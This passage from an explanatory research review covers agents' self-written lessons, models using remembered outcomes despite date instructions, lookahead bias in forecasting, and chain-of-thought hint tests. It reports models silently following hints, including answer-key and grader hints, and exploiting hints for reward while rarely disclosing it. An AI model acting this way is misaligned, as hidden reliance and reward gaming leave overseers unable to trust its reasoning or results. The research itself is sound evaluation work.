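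Later entries in a patient's record often reveal something about earlier ones, as the second X-ray does in Roese and Vohs's example, so a shift in judgement after seeing them is not enough to show hindsight bias. It also matters whether the question was about what happened or about what someone could have known at the time.

### Lessons written after good and bad luck

Nakayashiki's own experiment deals with this difficulty by holding the quality of a decision fixed and assigning its outcome. It concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Some agents write down lessons after a task and read them before the next one. ReasoningBank, a system that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025, uses one instruction for writing lessons after a success and another after a failure. If a good decision failed through bad luck, the agent may write a rule based on it. The judgement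 can then affect what the agent does next, whereas Baron and Hershey's students only rated decisions by their results.

Nakayashiki built 256 artificial situations, or worlds. Each has a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that can do it. The tools have invented names and cost the same. A log shows how each tool performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

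Nakayashiki kept only worlds in which the better tool remained well ahead after any single new result. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would still be the obvious choice.

Each world had four scripted versions of a previous run. The agent had chosen either the better or the worse tool, and the run had either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. The model under test wrote a lesson from each version, using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank.

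A new session of the same model then acted as the reader. It received the task, the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first. The note was one of four kinds:

- the lesson from that previous run
- the lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome
- an irrelevant fact about the task's setting
- a command to use the worse tool, with no reason

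Nakayashiki published the protocol and the analysis code before the main run, then collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider.

### Separating the lesson from the failure

Every reader knew how the previous run had ended. After a failure, a reader might avoid the better tool for that reason alone, whatever its note contained. Nakayashiki therefore used a difference-in-differences, which compares two changes. Let Y be the percentage of readers who chose the worse tool after a sound decision. The effect of the lesson is

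(Y[failure, lesson] − Y[success, lesson]) − (Y[failure, irrelevant fact] − Y[success, irrelevant fact])

The first bracket measures how much the previous result mattered to readers who had the lesson from that run. The second measures how much it mattered to readers who had the irrelevant fact. With the average rates from the 11 endpoints, this becomes

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points,

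with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

Almost all of the effect comes from lessons from runs in which the better tool failed by chance. Readers given such a lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Readers given the irrelevant fact did so in 0.4%, although they saw the same log and the same report of the failure. The rate was also 0.4% for readers given the lesson from a successful run. In the sample world, switching to the worse tool lowers the chance of success by about 24 percentage points, so an 11-point increase in such choices would lower reliability on the next run by a little under 3 points.

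The lesson had this effect only when the prompt also reported a failure. When the prompt reported that the better tool had succeeded, readers given the lesson from a failure chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. The advice in the lesson may have persuaded the readers, or they may have reacted to hearing about the failure twice. Nakayashiki suggests testing a note that records the failure without giving any advice.

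Good luck had no comparable effect. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, readers chose it again in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson from that success and in 0.3% when given the irrelevant fact. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. A large average effect is therefore very unlikely in these worlds, but lessons from lucky successes could still be harmful in some cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro's readers chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

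The writing instructions may explain why the results differed between good and bad luck. After a failure, ReasoningBank tells the model to consider why the run failed and how to prevent it, so the model has to look for a fault even if there was none. The instruction in the published code also calls for concrete recovery procedures, wording that is not in the original paper. Nakayashiki tested only the code's version, so the result may depend on that wording. The scripts also differed, in that the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

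### When one failure might mean something

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and in the other half it contained only the counts. The effect of a lesson from a chance failure was 4.2 percentage points with the statement and 18.1 without it, so about four-fifths of the average effect came from worlds without the statement.

In those worlds, trying the other tool was not clearly wrong, because a service that was unavailable last night may still be unavailable today. The lesson added no evidence, since the model that wrote it had seen only the same log and failed run. But the readers knew only that their notes came from earlier runs of the task, so they could reasonably have assumed that a lesson drew on experience missing from the log. Part of the 18.1-point effect may therefore be reasonable trust in a bad note, and the fault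 would then be in how the model writes lessons rather than how it reads them.

The 4.2-point effect is harder to justify, because the log showed that the fault was not continuing. In one of these worlds, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson advising an agent to switch tools within the same run if the first tool fails. The reader applied this advice to the first choice of the next run and picked the worse tool. When shown the irrelevant fact, the same model picked the better tool and explained that the previous failure did not affect the new run.

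The two halves of the experiment used different worlds, so they do not isolate the effect of the sentence about independence. Showing the same worlds with and without that sentence would be a better test.

### Differences between models and writing instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions, while still showing the model the outcome. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced ReasoningBank's two instructions with a single one that covered both successes and failures and told the model to state when nothing needed to change.

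The table gives the percentage of readers who chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | Lesson with added note | Lesson from single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
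| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Results varied widely around the 11.6% average. Three models never chose the worse tool in these conditions, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in nearly two-fifths of cases with its own lesson. By Nakayashiki's planned criteria, the first six models in the table showed a clear effect. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell just short because of a single answer, in which it named one tool but argued for the other.

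It is hard to tell from a lesson's text whether it will mislead. Two-thirds of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a chance failure named the worse tool, yet no readers of its lessons chose that tool. In one lesson, it defended the original decision and described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". None of Grok 4.7's lessons named the worse tool, but about a tenth of its readers switched to it. In one of those lessons, Grok advised, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." It had responded to an unlucky result by discounting its best evidence, much as Fischhoff's students changed their view of which facts mattered. Nakayashiki picked the published examples by fixed rules but did not measure how common such lessons were.

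Each model read only its own lessons, so the results cannot show whether Qwen 3.8 Max writes worse lessons than Claude Opus 5.5 or follows lessons less critically. Giving each model the other's lessons would help separate these two explanations.

Kimi K3 never followed the unexplained command to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 cases, but lessons from chance failures influenced both models. A test that used only planted commands would have missed the problem in both.

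On average, the note added to the instructions lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the single instruction lowered it to 3.1%. The note worked well for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 but did little for Kimi K3, and neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction both treated successes and failures alike and added the option to change nothing, so either or both could explain its lower average.

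Every error in the experiment was temporary, and the better tool always stayed better, so neither change was tried on a failure that an agent should learn from. If a tool had actually broken, a model encouraged to leave things as they were might have failed to record it. Nakayashiki did not test whether the gain in these worlds would come with that drawback.

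## Tests of whether a model can set aside an outcome it remembers

When a model learned an outcome in training, researchers can't remove it by editing the prompt, as they could in Nakayashiki's experiment. To try to get the forecast the model would have made without it, they usually give the model a date and tell it to use nothing it learned about later events. This method is called simulated ignorance, and it resembles the hypothetical design of Fischhoff's second experiment.

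Forecasting questions can test how well a model pretends not to know an outcome. A model may remember how an event turned out if it happened before the model's knowledge cutoff, but not if it happened after. If the model can set aside what it remembers, it should forecast events before and after the cutoff about equally well, provided the questions are equally hard. This matters because developers and investors often test forecasting systems on past events, which is called backtesting, instead of waiting months for new events to resolve.

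### Simulated and true ignorance

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' knowledge cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. Every model might remember the answers to the 201 questions that resolved before the earliest cutoff, but none could remember the answers to the 276 that resolved after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023.

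They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the theatre example, the answer-blind forecast of 45% would score (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30 once the night sold out, and the 85% forecast would score 0.02. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction moved the models' scores on the earlier questions only 48% of the way toward their scores on the later ones. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

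Asking for a chain of thought as well made little further difference to the scores. GPT-4o found no references to anything after the date in the prompt in about 98% of the chains, and human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. A model can therefore benefit from a remembered outcome without mentioning it, much as it can follow a hint without reporting it.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well) to write long chains of thought. Their remaining gap was larger than that of the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064. A gap of 0.07 is roughly the difference between always answering 50% and always assigning 58% to the outcome that happened. The reasoning models' chains were slightly cleaner (98.8% against 98.2%) and more often logically consistent (99.4% against 96.7%).

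Li and colleagues compared three models with six others that were trained differently. Both groups wrote almost entirely clean chains of reasoning, and both still did better on questions whose answers they might remember. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the remembered answer. Their data don't establish this, because the groups differed in many ways besides training method, and their cleanliness differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

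Individual examples are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, it answered 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, so it was clearly using later knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its reasoning mentioned a rough starting figure of 10% to 20%, based on how rarely such ceasefires happen. Memory of the outcome may have lowered the forecast to 4%, but ordinary reasoning about the war could also have done so.

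Li and colleagues contrast this with a forecast that gave a 45% chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025, which they treat as true ignorance. But they list Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff as January 2025, and the model's reasoning cited a report from November 2024. The forecast is better evidence that the model disregarded the date in the prompt than that it lacked later knowledge.

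### Whether later questions are harder

The later questions were slightly harder, but difficulty, at least as people experienced it, explains only a small part of the models' gaps. In the first two weeks of each question, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. That is a difference of 0.011, compared with 0.064 and 0.086 for the models.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff in September but before DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of the year. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because the questions were identical. General forecasting skill can't explain it either, because DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions whose outcomes neither model could remember (0.23 against 0.21).

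Another explanation is that DeepSeek's training data also covered the news of that autumn, which would have given it more background to these questions even if it had learned none of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this recency and show that it can closely resemble memory of the answers. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have remembered an outcome, and measured how far each model beat a crowd of forecasters. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by as much as 0.061. A model trained on text up to January has more information relevant to March than to December.

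An effect of 0.061 is nearly as large as the 0.064 gap that Li and colleagues found in their six ordinary models. A gap between earlier and later questions is therefore poor evidence by itself. The two studies used different models and questions, though, so recency may not have produced the whole gap.

The effect of recency should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes should stop at the model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore check whether scores suddenly worsen at that date, or compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. Li and colleagues reported that scores suddenly worsened by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff. This is their best evidence against both objections, although it comes from quarterly averages for two models.

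Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models scored better on earlier questions but showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested. A small jump at the cutoff doesn't rule out more leakage on questions about earlier events, because the first reports of an event may be too few, or arrive too late, to be included in the training data.

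They also show why a faint memory can matter. Suppose the model's honest forecast is h and the remembered outcome y pulls it a fraction w of the way:

p = (1 − w)h + wy, so (p − y)² = (1 − w)²(h − y)²

With w = 0.5, the theatre forecast rises from 45% to 72.5%, halfway to certainty, and its Brier score falls by about three-quarters, from 0.30 to 0.08. The formula assumes that memory always moves the forecast toward the true outcome, but a model's memory will sometimes be wrong.

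### Checking what a model remembers

Testing whether a model can set aside an outcome requires an outcome the model knows. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, distinguish memorization, which is having learned the later fact, from temporal leakage, which is using it despite an instruction to answer from an earlier date. For the two tasks in their benchmark about single events, they first ask the model for the fact with no date restriction and keep only the items it gets right. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) applies a similar filter, keeping some types of question only if every model answers them correctly without a cutoff prompt.

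In one task, the model is asked for the exact date of a surprising event, such as a shipwreck, as if it were a week, a month or a year before the event. The leakage rate is the percentage of remembered events for which the model gives the date. The table shows the rate when the prompt explicitly forbids using later information, and when the model answers an ordinary prompt and then checks its own answer for leakage.

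| Model | Instruction, one week before | Instruction, one year before | Self-check, one week before | Self-check, one year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 71.7% | 20.0% | 3.8% |

Developers have since replaced all three models, but the pattern across dates may still be informative. The models leaked more when the pretended date was close to the event, perhaps because they didn't represent dates precisely enough to distinguish one week from the next. But the question reveals that the event took place, so some models may have answered it as a request for the date rather than a test of foresight.

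The other task asks for a company's share price a year ahead. Liu and colleagues count an answer as leaked if it is within 3% of the true price, so a lucky forecast counts against the model. It seems more serious that an answer can pass this test even though the remembered price influenced it. An explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average distance between its answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491. GPT-4o seems to have avoided the remembered price partly by giving implausible ones, which a forecaster who didn't know the price would not do. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage rate fell from 36.2% to 5.9% while its distance from the analysts' forecasts hardly changed, so a model can reduce leakage without moving away from those forecasts.

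Setting aside later knowledge was no easier in longer answers. When Liu and colleagues asked for notable computer science papers published before a date within a given year, no prompting method brought the leakage rate below 38% for any model. The importance of papers now considered notable often became clear later, so it is hard to list them without using that knowledge.

### Later knowledge in the stated reasons

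Later knowledge is sometimes visible in a model's explanation. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) asked an older model, Llama 2, to predict companies' risks for 2020 from transcripts of their calls with investors between September and November 2019. The word "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. For the video company Zoom, the model also mentioned a shift to remote work, but this is much weaker evidence of later knowledge because an analyst in 2019 could have written it.

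Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) make this kind of inspection quantitative in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They use a model to split an explanation into factual claims, then search for the date on which each became public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the one in the prompt. Some leaked claims hardly affect the forecast, so the researchers weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast when that claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added.

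Take an explanation for the theatre with two claims. Claim A is that 140 seats had sold a week ahead. Claim B, which leaks, is that the box office turned people away on the night. Suppose the model's forecast is 40% with neither claim, 50% with A alone, 70% with B alone and 90% with both. Adding A raises the forecast by 10 points if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, for an average of 15. Adding B raises it by 30 or 40, for an average of 35. The leaked share is

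35 / (15 + 35) = 70%,

although only one of the two claims leaked. Real explanations often contain more than ten claims, so the researchers estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

They applied this measure to three models on 2,769 questions. On the 1,942 questions that resolved before every model's cutoff, when the models were told to respect an earlier date, the leaked share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the 827 questions that resolved after every cutoff, the share was between 0.2% and 0.6%, mostly because the models invented claims that happened to carry later dates. The measure therefore produces few false positives when a model works only from memory.

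The detection method can find only what a model writes down. It would give the one-sided theatre passage that argued for 85% a score of zero, since every fact in the passage was available a week before opening night. One of the researchers' own examples has the same weakness. They used three forecasting methods, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, to predict the outcome of *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, as of three weeks before the ruling. The forecasts gave the winning side a 65% to 85% chance. The detection method found no leaked claims, because the arguments relied on old precedents and the judges' known views. The researchers took this as a sign that legal forecasting resists leakage, but a model that remembered the ruling could have used it to decide which precedents to stress.

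Zhang and colleagues tried to show that the explanations drove the forecasts. They removed the final prediction from each explanation, gave the rest back to the same model and asked for a new prediction. For court cases and basketball salaries, the new predictions differed from the old ones by less than 0.3% on average. This shows that the explanations contain enough information to recover the forecasts, but the same could be true of post-hoc rationalizations.

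### Lookahead bias in finance

Economists use the term "lookahead bias" for the use of later information in a supposed forecast. Sarkar and Vafa split an outcome into a part that people could have predicted at the time and a part that nobody could, and define a forecast as having lookahead bias if it is correlated with the unpredictable part. In one of their tests, a model picked the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies with 70% to 80% accuracy, even though such races should be nearly unpredictable.

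Share prices are a common case where a good forecast might come from either skill or memory. On July 28, 2020, Bloomberg published the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". The next day, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) showed the headline to Llama 3.3, whose training data ends in December 2023, and asked whether the news was good for the share price. The model answered "good" with complete confidence and explained, "Loan to produce Covid-19 drug ingredients boosts prospects."

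That is a sensible reading of the headline. The researchers then removed the headline and gave the model only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the rise. They asked whether the price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. It plainly had the outcome in memory, but this result doesn't show whether the memory or the headline produced the first answer.

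To investigate that across many cases, Gao and colleagues define Lookahead Propensity as

LAP = P(up) + P(down),

where the probabilities come from the question without a headline. A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it chooses "unknown". The test is whether the model's reading of headlines predicts returns better when LAP is high.

They ran it on 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, coding the model's readings as −1 for bad, 0 for neutral and 1 for good. Each one-step improvement in the reading went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1. In a second application, which predicted companies' investment from calls with investors, high LAP also strengthened the predictions, but by less.

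LAP fell almost to zero in 2024, just after the training data ended, which is strong evidence that it measures memory. It is less certain that memory caused the better predictions. LAP was highest for share prices in 2020, a year of large price movements and heavy coverage, and headlines may have a larger effect on prices on the days that the press later writes about most. Gao and colleagues found no significant link between LAP and accuracy in 2024, but by then LAP was so close to zero everywhere that it varied too little for a useful comparison.

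The headlines also contained useful information. In 2024, when the model could not have remembered any returns, headlines it rated one step better still went with returns 0.44 points higher. So lookahead bias can inflate a forecasting record without accounting for all of it.

### Training only on earlier text

Hiding names and dates from a model is a common way to try to prevent lookahead bias, but Sarkar and Vafa found that a model could identify 70% of companies from investor calls with the names removed. A more thorough remedy is to build a model that has never seen later text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They dated each page by when a web crawler saved it, so a page dated 2015 may be much older but can't contain news from 2016.

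Later knowledge could also have entered through the examples used to teach these models to follow instructions, because a current model wrote them. Yan and colleagues required every example to use only content from a document of the right year, plus common connecting words. As a check, they measured how well each model predicted company headlines from different quarters. The 2020 model's predictions grew steadily worse for headlines after 2020, as expected if its knowledge stops there.

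The procedure may not remove all later knowledge. Sarkar and Vafa warn that such knowledge can also enter through the choice of training text, even if all the text is old. Yan and colleagues used a current model to choose which documents to turn into examples, but it selected for quality rather than historical importance, so any resulting leak is probably small.

They then classified 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 twice, once with the model from the year before each headline and once with the 2024 model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the earlier models' readings went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher, compared with 0.330 for the 2024 model. Where the 2024 model's reading differed from the earlier model's, the difference also predicted returns, by 0.264 points for a typical disagreement. The newer models score slightly higher on general language tests, which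 may explain some of their advantage. A second series of dated models showed the same advantage, but a third showed no significant one.

These models have 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, so they can't show what a leading model would have forecast without its later knowledge. Retraining a large model for every date would be very expensive. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains existing models further to use only information from before a given date. The rate of leaked claims was 0.6% to 3.7%, compared with 2% to 13% for other methods. This measure counts claims in the explanation, so a model could improve on it by learning to leave later facts unstated while still relying on them.

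### Outcomes that leak through search

Most forecasting systems also search the web, which can reveal an outcome that the model never learned. Date filters don't fully prevent this, because a page published before the cutoff date may have later edits or links to newer stories. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. The search results included important later information for 71% of the questions and the answer for 41%. A model that read pages with leaks had a Brier score of about 0.10 (lower is better), compared with 0.24 when it read pages without leaks.

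Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with their claim-by-claim method. On questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, date-filtered search raised the leaked share from below 1% to 17–19%. A stricter system that checked every claim and discarded those with later dates reduced it to 3–4%.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, concluded that leakage through search had not materially affected the results of a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They estimated that about 1.65% of the system's search results revealed later information. Its Brier score on past questions was 0.1159. The score rose to 0.1161 when they removed everything that an automated checker flagged, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags.

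The two leakage rates conflict less than they appear to, because one is a share of search results and the other is a share of questions. If each result has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, a forecaster that reads 40 results per question will see at least one leak on about half of its questions. The search services and filters also differed. Still, the nearly unchanged score is good evidence that leaks did not produce most of the AIA Forecaster's accuracy.

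It is not a strict upper limit on their effect, because some leaks would have survived the filtering. In a manual audit of 502 search records, the automated checker caught 16 of 25 real leaks. These checks also do not address what the underlying model remembered from training.

Developers now often combine several protections. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with a date filter, a model that checks the results for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions. Even a correct date filter can let the answer through if it was public before the official resolution date. *OracleProto* (2026) found this in a question about a race in Monaco, where a report of the race was dated the last permitted day.

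If an event hasn't happened yet, neither a model's memory nor its search results can contain the outcome. Alur and colleagues ran their system on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, while the markets were still open. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market prices. The sample is too small to say that the system was better than the market.

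## Tests with hints and leaked answers in the prompt

An answer can influence a model without appearing in its chain of thought, as Li and colleagues found with remembered outcomes. Most experiments that test this with answers in the prompt add a hint favouring one option to a multiple-choice question. They measure how often a model follows the hint and how often its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

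### The paired-prompt test

*Lie to Me*, a study of 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, used the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint, and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question separately, with a hint that favours a wrong option.
3. Keep the pair only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run acknowledges the hint.

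The third step keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because in the others there is no influence to report. If the hint favours C, a model that answers B both times is excluded, and so is one that moves from B to D. The disclosure rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

A single switch to the hinted answer can still happen by chance, because a model's answers may vary between runs. Suppose the hint points to C but has no effect, and the model picks C in 20% of runs with or without it. In 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), the model will pick another answer without the hint and C with it, which will look like influence. An accurate chain of thought would not cite the hint as a reason in those cases, and the test would wrongly count the omission as a failure.

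*Lie to Me* reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes answers more repeatable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) sampled each model's answers repeatedly without a hint to estimate how often the model would choose each option anyway.

Researchers usually hint at wrong answers because, when a model switches to a correct one, it is harder to tell whether it followed the hint or solved the problem on the second attempt. But the answers people supply after an event, or when writing training examples, are usually correct. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests with wrong answers may therefore overestimate how often models acknowledge correct ones.

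### How the denominator changes the rate

Suppose an experimenter gives two models 1,000 questions each, all with hints toward wrong answers. The first model moves to the hinted option 300 times and acknowledges the hint in 180 of those cases. The second moves 50 times and acknowledges the hint in 15. The first has a disclosure rate of 60%, and the second 30%. But the first follows the hint without acknowledging it on 12% of all questions (120 of 1,000), and the second on 3.5% (35 of 1,000).

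The disclosure rate is useful to someone who wants to know whether a chain will reveal an influence when there is one. The other figure is more useful to someone deciding which model to use, because it also reflects how easily hints sway each model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, report both and relate them as

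silent following = rate of following × (1 − rate of disclosure).

For the first model, that is 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.12.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a narrower denominator. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and then got wrong by following it. If 200 of the first model's 300 moves started from a correct answer, and the model acknowledged the hint in 150 of those, its disclosure rate would be 75% instead of 60% for the same behaviour. The restriction makes it easier to attribute the error to the hint. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, which make a model less likely to guess the hinted answer.

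### Disclosure rates since 2023

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's team ordered the answer options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter on the next question, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed reasons for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

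Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to *Lie to Me*, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning based on the final answer raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

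*Lie to Me* used the same six categories of hint on 498 questions from the same tests. Five were written text, and the sixth put the target answer first in the list of options. The sixth changed only 186 answers, so the study left it out of the comparison of disclosure rates. On the other five, the models moved to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

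Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, a companion paper by the same author, gives the number of moves for each model. Each model had 2,490 runs with the written hints, so the share of all runs in which it silently followed one can be calculated. These are the results for seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Moves to the hinted answer | Moves that disclosed the hint | Silent moves as a share of all hinted runs |
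|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 17.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 14.8% |

Seed-1.6-Flash had by far the lowest disclosure rate, but it silently followed hints slightly less often than Qwen3.5-27B because it followed fewer hints overall. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 had almost the same disclosure rate, but DeepSeek-R1 silently followed hints twice as often.

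Model size explained little of the variation in disclosure. Two models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, had disclosure rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. *Lie to Me* attributes such differences mainly to training. This is plausible, but the paper compared finished models that differed in many ways, without experimentally varying their training.

The study also searched the chains of thought and the final responses separately for hint-related keywords, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Lie to Me* calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and there is little reason to mention a hint in a short reply to that request. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the responses would have missed most of the disclosures.

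### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A chain of thought may mention a professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the classifier. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns found disclosure in 74.4% of them. A pipeline that passed the remaining cases to three judge models raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, found disclosure in 69.7%.

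The difference was much larger for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is X | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose X in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata gives X | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects X | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed X | 88.4% | 79.4% |

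For the professor hint, the pipeline counted 883 cases as disclosure that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The pipeline accepted any chain of thought that matched one of its patterns, so most of the 883 probably mentioned the professor without clearly relying on the professor's opinion.

*Lie to Me* concludes from Claude Sonnet 4's figures that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, perhaps because deferring to others conflicts with training that encourages independent reasoning. But the pipeline's disclosure rate was highest for the professor hint. The low rate for the earlier conversation is better supported, since it was the lowest under one method and the second lowest under the other.

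*Lie to Me* also describes the ranking of models as stable across the two methods, but Young's results do not support this. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Published rates at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints are hard to compare, and none should be treated as a fixed property of the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported 39%, while a study by Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found 59%. The three classifiers in Young's paper gave 74.8%, 91.6% and 94.8%. The studies also used different hints. Those in *Lie to Me* were more explicit than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, which may have made them easier to acknowledge.

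### Newer models and cues from tools

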